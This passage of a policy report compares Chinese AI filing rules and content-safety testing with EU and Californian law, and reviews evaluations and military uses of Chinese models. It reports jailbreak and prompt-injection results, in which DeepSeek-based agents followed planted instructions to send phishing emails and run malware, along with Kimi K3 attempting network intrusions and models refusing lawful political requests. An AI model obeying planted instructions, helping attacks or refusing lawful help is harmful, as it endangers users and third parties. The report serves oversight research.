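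Chinese rules require a short registry entry, a public explanation of recommendation algorithms and labels on synthetic content, but they don't require a company to release weights or write papers. Almost everything outsiders know about the inside of a Chinese model comes from what its developer chose to share, usually to get programmers to adopt the model or to impress engineers. A company can stop sharing when those reasons no longer apply. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

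Publishing a model also creates a safety risk. If the researcher in Toronto can remove a model's refusals, a criminal can too, and Alibaba cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### What European and Californian law makes public

Three foreign laws require companies to publish more than the Chinese rules do. The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and its AI Act covers AI systems and models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

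| Subject | China | European Union | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a feed ranks posts | Basic principles and main mechanisms | Main parameters, in the terms of service | Not covered |
| Audits of large platforms | None published | Yearly independent audit, published | Not covered |
| Training data | Confidential filing | Public summary | Not covered |
| Plans for catastrophic risks | No duty to publish | Filed with the EU's AI Office; public summary in some cases | Published by large developers |
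| Risk assessments of a new model | Confidential filing | Mostly confidential | Public summary at release, from large developers |
| Serious incidents | Reported to the authorities, mainly for unlawful content | Reported to the AI Office | Reported to the state, which publishes anonymous totals from 2027 |

Article 16 of China's recommendation rules and Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act both require platforms to explain their recommendations, and a company could probably satisfy both with nearly the same document. The two laws differ much more in who is allowed to check the explanation.

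ByteDance is subject to both the European and Chinese rules. In Europe, its subsidiary TikTok must pay for an independent audit each year, publish the result along with an assessment of the risks its service creates, and give approved researchers access to data. In China, Douyin publishes an explanation and an animation. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data. Still, a researcher whom TikTok turns away can complain to a regulator that can fine the company, and the Chinese rules give researchers no comparable right if Douyin refuses them.

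For dangerous capabilities, SB 53 is the most interesting comparison. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and any role outside evaluators played. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company writes both documents and may black out trade secrets, so the public still has to trust the company to some extent, but a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the law.

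These laws may also apply to Chinese developers. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the training data, even if the model's weights are open. California's SB 53 probably did not apply to Qwen 3, which was trained with about a twentieth of the law's compute threshold, but a later model could cross it.

It is harder to show that disclosure laws change what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But several of these companies had frameworks before any law required them, and Mistral, which is based in the EU, had none and got the institute's lowest score.

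### Whether filing takes the place of publication

A company that has satisfied its regulator may see little point in satisfying anyone else. The safety index offers some support for this idea, since its reviewers criticised Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. If a developer has already given the CAC a long report on its risks, a public version only adds work and legal exposure.

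However, Mistral and xAI, which have no such filing system, did not answer the institute's questionnaire either, and Mistral has no published framework. Competition and secrecy are enough to explain their silence and may be enough to explain Alibaba's.

The record on recommendation algorithms also suggests that filing with the regulator has not displaced public disclosure. Jie Zhang (2025), who led the research on Alibaba for Ranking Digital Rights, wrote that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had for years been among the least transparent companies it evaluated. In the 2025 index, the three improved more than any other company on disclosures about their governance. Alibaba also became the first Chinese company to explain in detail how its main algorithms work, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*. This happened after the filing duty began. Over the same period, X's score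 fell by almost 15 points.

Ranking Digital Rights credits the improvement mainly to Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and pressure from international investors. Filing may also have helped, since a company that has described its algorithm for officials can publish a simpler version with little extra effort. But Tencent and Baidu remained vague on subjects the government cares about. Tencent publishes monthly reports on its removal of illegal content without saying how much it removes, and Baidu discloses little about government requests for user data, as Global Voices reports.

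DeepSeek had already filed with the CAC when it published its AI model R1 with open weights and a detailed paper. The revised version of the paper, published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, added details about training data and safety in response to the reviewers. Filing evidently did not stop the company from publishing, and the journal's reviewers brought about more public disclosure on R1's safety than the registry had.

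A proper test of whether filing displaces publication would compare how much the same companies published before and after the filing duty began. The transparency index can't provide this comparison, because Stanford didn't score Alibaba or DeepSeek until 2025. Researchers could instead compare a company's public chatbots, which go through filing, with models it sells only abroad. If filing displaces publication, the company should publish less about the chatbots.

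On present evidence, filing seems to have little effect on what Chinese companies publish. They publish when it wins them customers or when officials insist, as the Beijing regulator did in August 2025. So far officials have insisted on explanations of feeds and delivery times. They could ask for more with little extra work, since the registry already has a public page for each algorithm. A line added to that page could list the tests for dangerous capabilities that the company has run, or state that it has run none.

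## Whether content controls prepare regulators for dangerous capabilities

A company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China must send officials the questions it used to test the model. Officials keep their own tests secret, but a published standard sets out what companies' questions should cover.

The standard exists in two versions. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turned it into a national standard, in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both versions, as did Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who defends China's quick, targeted rules. DeepSeek helped draft the second.

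### Thirty-one risks

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups, with minimum numbers of test questions and blocked keywords:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 | 100 |
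| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | None |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 | None |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 | None |

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft national standard, concludes from this weighting that political censorship comes first.

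The 31 risks do not include help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A question about writing malware could come under the catch-all heading for other illegal content, but a company can write 50 questions for that heading without asking about malware.

The general provisions of the 2024 document told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document included no tests for these risks, and the national standard omits the passage.

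### Checking the data and the answers

A homework start-up in Shanghai would begin by checking its training data. It would sample each source, such as an online forum, before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the material was "illegal and unhealthy", the start-up would not be allowed to use that source. It could still use a forum where 40 of every 1,000 posts were in that category.

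The company then filters all the data it has kept and checks the result twice. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean, and software scans at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

To check the model's answers, the company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

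The company runs these tests itself. It may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically nobody had. Under the national standard, the tests count only what the model produces before any filter changes it. Officials with an ordinary test account can't easily measure that, so they could learn more about it from the company's results than from their own tests.

Companies must also repeat their assessment after "important" updates and keep records of it. The standard does not define "important", and companies again carry out the assessment themselves.

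### One model passes and another fails

These two models are invented, but the thresholds are those of the standard:

| Test | Needed to pass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers to 1,000 questions, judged by people | At least 900 | 931 | 985 |
| Clean answers to 1,000 questions, judged by software | At least 900 | 946 | 991 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 288 | 299 |
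| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Model B produced much less forbidden material than Model A, but it fails because it refused 9% of the ordinary questions, perhaps including some about the Qing emperors. Its developer has to make it answer more ordinary questions about China without producing too many forbidden answers.

The 90% pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can pass even if it does very badly on one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. Officials would presumably notice that failure in their own tests because they care about separatism, but they might miss a similar failure on hacking because they might not test for it.

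Chance also affects whether a model passes. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions in the long run has a slightly better than even chance of passing on a sample of 300, while one that refuses 97% has about a 98% chance. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends aiming for 97% and writing 5,000 to 10,000 questions. According to Bit Wise, NetEase's reason is that provincial CAC offices often demand more than the standard does.

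### How the same routine could cover hacking

Little of this routine is specific to politics. If the CAC wanted to know whether chatbots help with cyberattacks, TC260 could add a 32nd risk to the list. Companies would write questions about it, train their models to refuse them and submit the results with the rest. Officials could add their own questions and hold back a model that failed.

Bit Wise similarly argues that the filing system as a whole, if it works as a licence, might one day become a strong tool against the risks of the most advanced AI. Pi and colleagues also interpret large-model filing as concerned with a model's "latent technical capability", not only with how a service affects its users.

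Companies also have relevant skills. They employ people who write safety rules for annotators, train software to recognise forbidden content and retrain models that produce it. Much the same methods can train a model not to explain how to make nerve gas. The 2024 document lists malware and biological weapons, so its drafters had evidently thought about these risks, even if they did not yet know how to test for them.

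### What a refusal test misses

A 95% refusal rate is less adequate when a single answer can do great harm. The government can tolerate an occasional forbidden remark about history, but one set of working instructions for a pathogen may be all a terrorist needs. Someone who asks a model for such instructions 20 times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, has a 64% chance of getting them at least once.

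Refusals also don't show whether a model could do what it was asked. This is crucial for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. To assess the danger, officials have to measure the model's capabilities directly.

Testing for dangerous capabilities takes different expertise from controlling content. A keyword list is little use against hacking, because a request to find a flaw in code looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or the programmer who has to fix it. Testers need a practice network for the model to attack and people who can judge what it did, while biological tests need biologists. Testing for attempts to evade human control is harder still, because a model might behave well only while it is being tested. The standard does not require red-teaming, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave.

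Like the filing rules, the standard misses models that companies use only internally, because it is meant mainly for public-opinion services.

Political control may also encourage habits that undermine safety testing. A developer that could lose its launch over one awkward answer has good reason to make its model evasive and to avoid recording how the model responds under pressure. Safety testers need models that reveal their capabilities and companies that report bad results. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may already use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators.

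The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model. They found sensitive material in 6% of the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and labelled this a new type of content risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Safety researchers read such reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone. If companies train models to keep politically sensitive material out of their reasoning, those signs may become harder to find.

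### The same petition in Beijing and Washington

Studies have measured how differently Chinese models behave on political subjects. The results also matter for safety because they suggest how precisely a company can shape what its model refuses.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from subjects that the Chinese government had censored online and from Human Rights Watch reports, and generally asked each one in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the refusal rates were:

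| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| The five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 2.8% |

When the Chinese models did answer, they were sometimes badly wrong. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A model with poor knowledge might also invent this, so not every error is censorship.

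*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that varied only the place named in a request. Each request was for help with a lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, in China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. In English, the four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented towns.

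These models also refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed a view. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests for help organising it. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the government worries more about collective action than about criticism.

The models still refused 42% of requests that merely criticised the government, but not because they couldn't distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify such requests instead of helping with them, the three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% as involving no mobilisation.

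An inspector who counts only refusals can miss part of the effect and think the models more helpful than they are. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of the political requests, up from 2% in English. Such an answer might point the user to official channels without declining to help.

### How much of this comes from regulation

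Neither study proves that the rules caused the refusals, though Pan and Xu have some suggestive evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation. Language also made less difference than the model's country of origin, so Chinese-language training data can't fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, which came out before the generative AI measures took effect, refused least, but it also had academic origins and is only one model.

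Liu and colleagues' design is better for showing what the models react to, because it changes only the place, but it cannot show why they react. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

The American models in the same experiment complicate this explanation. They refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, although Chinese law does not govern how they answer users in English. Something else, such as training data or general caution about activism in China, must account for that. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that researchers have also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus give answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.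 *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) cautions that a model may refuse only because it does not recognise the person in the question.

Still, the Chinese standard explicitly calls for refusals on political subjects, and the gap between domestic and foreign requests is far larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Regulation is very probably part of the cause. Comparing a company's model before and after filing could show how much regulation contributes.

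### Hacking tests on Chinese models

British and American government institutes ran the most detailed recent test of a Chinese model's dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

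In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In another, called "The Last Ones", it had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
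| Flaws it used to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | Not given here | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | Not given here | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models. But it completed the attack once, so it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself if somebody gives it a way in. The test network had no defenders or alarms, which real networks often have.

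The finding about safeguards is more relevant to Chinese oversight. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results are not a direct comparison of the two countries' protections. They do show that a leading Chinese developer released a model that will try to break into a network when asked.

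Liu and colleagues quote an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, refusing to help organise a lawful petition in Chinese cities but readily explaining how to do so in Canada. The comparison with the hacking tests is rough because it involves two model versions and two kinds of test, but it suggests that Moonshot can train a model to make fine political distinctions and has put less effort into stopping it from hacking. If the CAC demanded refusals on hacking as firmly as it does on politics, Moonshot could probably make its models refuse more often.

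Older American results support the same conclusion. In 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

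CAISI also measured political distortion. In one dataset, another DeepSeek model, V3.1, repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while American models did so in 2 to 3%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI works for the government of China's main rival, so it is worth looking for confirmation, and the British institute's participation in the Kimi test provides some.

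Chinese bodies also run safety tests that look beyond politics, and they publish unflattering results. In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

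CAICT leaves model names out of most of its results, so a hospital choosing a model can't tell which to avoid. Companies register for its tests voluntarily and receive certificates, and nothing suggests that a poor grade would stop a launch. ChinAI also reports an interview with Zhang Linghan on how China regulates the most advanced AI. The rules do not require regular red-teaming, and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

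### Wider risks in documents that bind nobody

Chinese officials have written about a growing range of dangers in a separate series of documents. TC260 published the first, the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, in September 2024 to build agreement on AI risks among governments, companies and researchers.

The second version, published a year later, classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted its concern about people misusing open models and about humans losing control of AI.

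The third version came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more intelligent. It also describes signs that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human foresight and control. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

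This is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the 31 risks are. But the same framework calls promoting innovation the first priority, and it is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

TC260 has also drafted a standard for grading AI applications by risk, which it released for comment on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would consider where an application is used, what task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. They would then combine the likelihood and severity of harm to assign one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". If more than one grade applied, they would use the strictest.

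Under this method, an agent that sends emails and moves money should get a higher grade than a chatbot that only talks. The current filing system does not make this distinction. The draft's list of risks also covers computer systems and the physical world. But the draft grades applications, so a powerful model with no application yet might get no grade. China Briefing gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, but the year is probably a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release.

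| Text | Does it bind companies? | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, if they serve the public | No specific test |
| Technical document (2024) | Not by law, but written for use in filing | Mentioned, without tests |
| National standard (2025) | Not by law, but the benchmark for filing | Not among the 31 risks |
| Governance frameworks (2024 to 2026) | No | Discussed more fully over time |
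| Draft grading standard (2026) | No, as a draft | Would count autonomy and severity of harm |

Even within the national standard, some requirements carry more weight than others. The main text has the 90% pass mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources. The refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", but the 2024 document had them in its main text. A provincial official can still insist on the refusal rates, because the company needs that official's approval.

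The wider concerns have therefore appeared mostly in non-binding texts. Regulators could still add them to the filing system, much as they later expanded the brief article on labels into a detailed labeling standard. However, the national standard dropped the passage on malware and biological weapons.

### Registries for the most advanced models

Some researchers outside China have proposed registries designed for dangerous capabilities from the start. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon et al., 2024) recommends that governments keep national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would report details such as a model's architecture, size, and the data and computing power used to train it. The aim is to give governments the kind of basic knowledge about AI that they already have about other high-impact industries.

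China requires services to register based on their possible influence on the public. A registry of advanced models needs a technical trigger instead, such as the computing power threshold in California's SB 53. Such a trigger can apply before a model has any users, so it could cover the internal models that Chinese filing misses. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold.

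Besides registration, a government would need test results like those for Kimi K3, and staff who understood them, to know what a model can do. China already has a working system of pre-launch tests, but nobody has publicly shown that they cover dangerous capabilities.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration partly by requiring other companies to use only registered models. The 2024 Chinese document similarly required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose one that had completed filing. Bit Wise reports that some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while several lawyers thought a company could still use a foreign model if it retrained the model enough. The national standard leaves out this requirement.

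## What the civilian rules reveal and hide about military AI

None of the three Chinese AI texts mentions the armed forces. Military systems fall outside them because of how each text defines the services it covers, and the details of those definitions affect what anyone can infer from the registry.

### How the definitions leave the army out

The recommendation rules apply to anyone who uses recommendation algorithms to provide "Internet information services" in mainland China (Article 2, AGORA text). The deep synthesis rules use the same term, which comes from the State Council's general regulation on internet information services and means providing information to online users over the internet. A navy computer that picks out a submarine from underwater noise falls outside this definition, however advanced its algorithm is, because it sends its results to a crew over a closed network.

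The generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public. Their exemption for unreleased models doesn't mention the military, but a model on a military network would fall outside the measures anyway because it has no public users. The filing duty is narrower and applies only to services that can influence public opinion, so it wouldn't cover a targeting system.

Article 54 of the Data Security Law, one of the parent laws of the AI rules, leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the commission does this "according to provisions separate from this Law", which suggests that the law doesn't apply to the military at all. The Chinese original is closer to the translation in the Cyber Policy Portal (2021), where the commission writes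 separate measures "in accordance with this Law". In either version the article is about data, so it affects how a unit stores its sonar recordings but doesn't explain why the unit's AI stays out of the registry.

The CAC also has no command over the army. Article 15 of China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* has the Central Military Commission lead and administer the development of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs both that commission and the party commission that the CAC serves, so information from both could reach him, but nothing in the AI rules requires the CAC to pass it on.

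The gap in coverage depends on how a system is used, not on who owns it. If the army launched a public recruitment chatbot, none of the three texts would clearly exempt it. But a private company's targeting software would stay out of the registry even if the company had filed all its civilian products.

### What a supplier's civilian filings give away

Finding no military systems in the registry is therefore not evidence that the army has few of them. The filings might still reveal a little about military AI, because some companies serve both civilian and military customers.

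The speech-recognition company iFlytek opened its chatbot SparkDesk to the public in September 2023, after the authorities approved it (Ma, 2023, *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public*). A closely connected company, iFlytek Digital, won 20 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). One contract was for processing and translating speech, and another was for a decision-support system.

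SparkDesk's registry entry shows that iFlytek works on language, which the company already advertises, but it would not lead a reader to the contracts. The connection between iFlytek and iFlytek Digital also takes some research to find. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the people behind the new owners were iFlytek executives.

A researcher could do this on a larger scale by matching the army's suppliers against the organisations in the registry. That would show which suppliers also sell AI to the public and what kind. But many suppliers make drones, sensors or simulators and have no public chatbot or feed to register. A parent company may also file under one name while its subsidiary bids under another. The CAC could learn somewhat more because it sees the civilian product's training datasets, but it still would not see what the company changed for a military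 customer.

### Other laws keep military information secret

The AI rules don't explain the rest of what outsiders can't see, though they are easy to blame because the CAC also helps to enforce military secrecy. In February 2025, the CAC and nine other bodies issued measures on online military information, which took effect on 1 March. One of the ten was the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department, which handles propaganda and loyalty in the armed forces.

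*Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes the main articles. Article 14 forbids content containing military secrets, defence industry secrets or unpublished information. Article 13 bans 12 more categories, including the view that the army should answer to the nation instead of the party. Sites that carry military information must have editorial staff with "political literacy". Military-themed accounts must verify their operators and display a special marker, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media.

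The ban on unpublished information probably matters most for research on AI. It could cover a hobbyist's photo of an unfamiliar drone, even if the hobbyist knows no secrets, because no information about the drone has been published. Military enthusiasts used to be a key source on new Chinese weapons, and the authorities have arrested several people for photographing bases and equipment. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) warned that the measures could restrict the open sources that analysts use to follow the PLA. In August 2025 the CAC published examples of accounts that had broken the measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China investigation into illegal and irregular military-related self-media accounts* (2025).

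These measures have a history separate from that of the civilian algorithm rules. The Jamestown Foundation connects them with leaks, fake official websites and fear of damaging posts about corruption and veterans' protests. A magazine for military journalists called for a rule with exactly this name in May 2021, three months before the CAC published its first draft rules on algorithms.

Other laws limit the data that may leave China. Under the Data Security Law, a company that unlawfully exports "important data" faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in serious cases, according to DigiChina's copy of the Chinese text. Article 36 forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It does not mention foreign scholars, but a cautious company may refuse them too. In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic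 papers, suspended many foreign universities' access to some of its collections, including dissertations, citing the rules on data exports.

The algorithm rules contribute only indirectly to this. They require platforms to delete unlawful information, and the military measures widen what counts as unlawful. But platforms already had a similar duty under the Cybersecurity Law, so they would probably have deleted the photograph of the drone even without the algorithm rules.

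### What the army asks companies to build

The army has published more about its AI than the civilian registry has. China's large defence companies have struggled to develop some of the technology the army wants, so it has turned to commercial firms, and those that have never worked with the military need some way to learn its requirements. CSET collected two sets of the army's procurement documents, both from January 2023 to December 2024.

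One set contains 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, averaging about $747,000. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. However, 243 of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those 243 were founded after 2010. Together, the 243 won 764 contracts, averaging about $170,000.

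The other set contains more than 9,000 requests for proposals, in which the army described what it wanted to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting. The army asked for:

- software that predicts unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data
- better recognition of submarines by sound, and better homing for torpedoes
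- algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and which way it is facing
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- tools for making and detecting deepfakes

These procurement records are good evidence of what the army is interested in, but much weaker evidence of what it has. A request shows what some unit wanted and an award shows whom the army agreed to pay, but neither shows that the product worked or that anyone has used it in an operation. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and the researchers found no major weapons systems among them. The contracts with published values totaled $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year.

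The samples are probably skewed too. The army published the requests partly to attract newcomers, whereas established suppliers can get work by private invitation or through classified contracts, so the army may depend less on young private firms than public notices suggest. The "AI-related" category also includes virtual reality and data collection. In the requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" sometimes means only an object to observe.

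The requests have since gone offline. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, but invite readers with questions to contact them. The study is therefore harder to check than one based on public records, and will be harder to repeat for later years if new requests also disappear.

### Registered models on closed networks

Since 2024, some military notices have named Chinese models that anyone can download. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on such models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records that it cites:

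| Date of notice | What the army wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network that units could adapt | GLM (Zhipu, now Z.ai) |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
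| 10 July 2026 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this the committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had some kind of link, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The claim about Zhipu deserves more caution than the dated notices, because the committees' Republican chairmen want the government to restrict Chinese models and part of the evidence is in a classified annex.

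Earlier reporting supports this. A Reuters review in October 2025 drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. The version in the Taipei Times (2025) describes the P60, a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek, but adds that the extent of deployment is a state secret. BusinessWorld (2025), which also carried the review, reports that a dozen army tenders that year indicated use of DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* traces similar purchases on the army's procurement platform.

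The companies behind these models have filed their public chatbots, but the filings cover none of the uses in the table. An army unit that wants a model for its training range could download DeepSeek's weights, copy them to a network with no internet connection and train the model further on its own manuals. No one would be offering a service to the public, and DeepSeek might not even know. Even if its engineers helped, they would not be "technical supporters" under the deep synthesis rules, because there would be no internet service for them to support. The CAC might have tested the public chatbot on political questions a year earlier, but that test would not show how well the unit's version can attack a network.

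AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters story, reports on more than 80 papers and patents showing that the army's researchers also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. The researchers' own publications were again more revealing than any filing.

### Deepfakes aimed at foreign audiences

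The deep synthesis rules ban fake news and require labels on misleading synthetic media. Probasco and colleagues found that China's army was trying to buy tools to make such media. One request described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages into a library of fake samples. Operators could then search the library and replace the faces and heads of people in videos. Another unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The army also wanted to defend against deepfakes, and one request called for four detection models and three datasets for testing them.

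The best-documented uses abroad involve a network of fake accounts called Spamouflage. In early 2023 the research company Graphika found it promoting videos from an invented broadcaster, Wolf News, whose presenters were AI avatars made with a British company's software. On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, the network posted audio, probably AI-generated, in which the businessman Terry Gou, who had left the race two months earlier, seemed to endorse a candidate. Microsoft reported the case and said YouTube removed the clip before many people heard it.

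The evidence links this network more to the police than to the army. In 2023, Meta traced it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The procurement requests show that the army wants similar tools, but not that it has used them on a foreign public.

Article 6 of the deep synthesis rules, in the AGORA text, binds "any organization or individual" and makes no exception for the state. As written, it applies to an official who fakes a Taiwanese politician's voice with a public Chinese app just as it does to the man in Hechi who faked a car crash. But the police would have to enforce it against a campaign that other police officers may be running. A campaign can also avoid the rules by using foreign software, as Wolf News did, or a system the state runs for itself.

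### Military exemptions in Europe and the United States

Civilian AI laws elsewhere also leave out the army. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to bridge inspectors, only the civilian version has to comply. China's rules have almost the same effect, though they don't mention the army.

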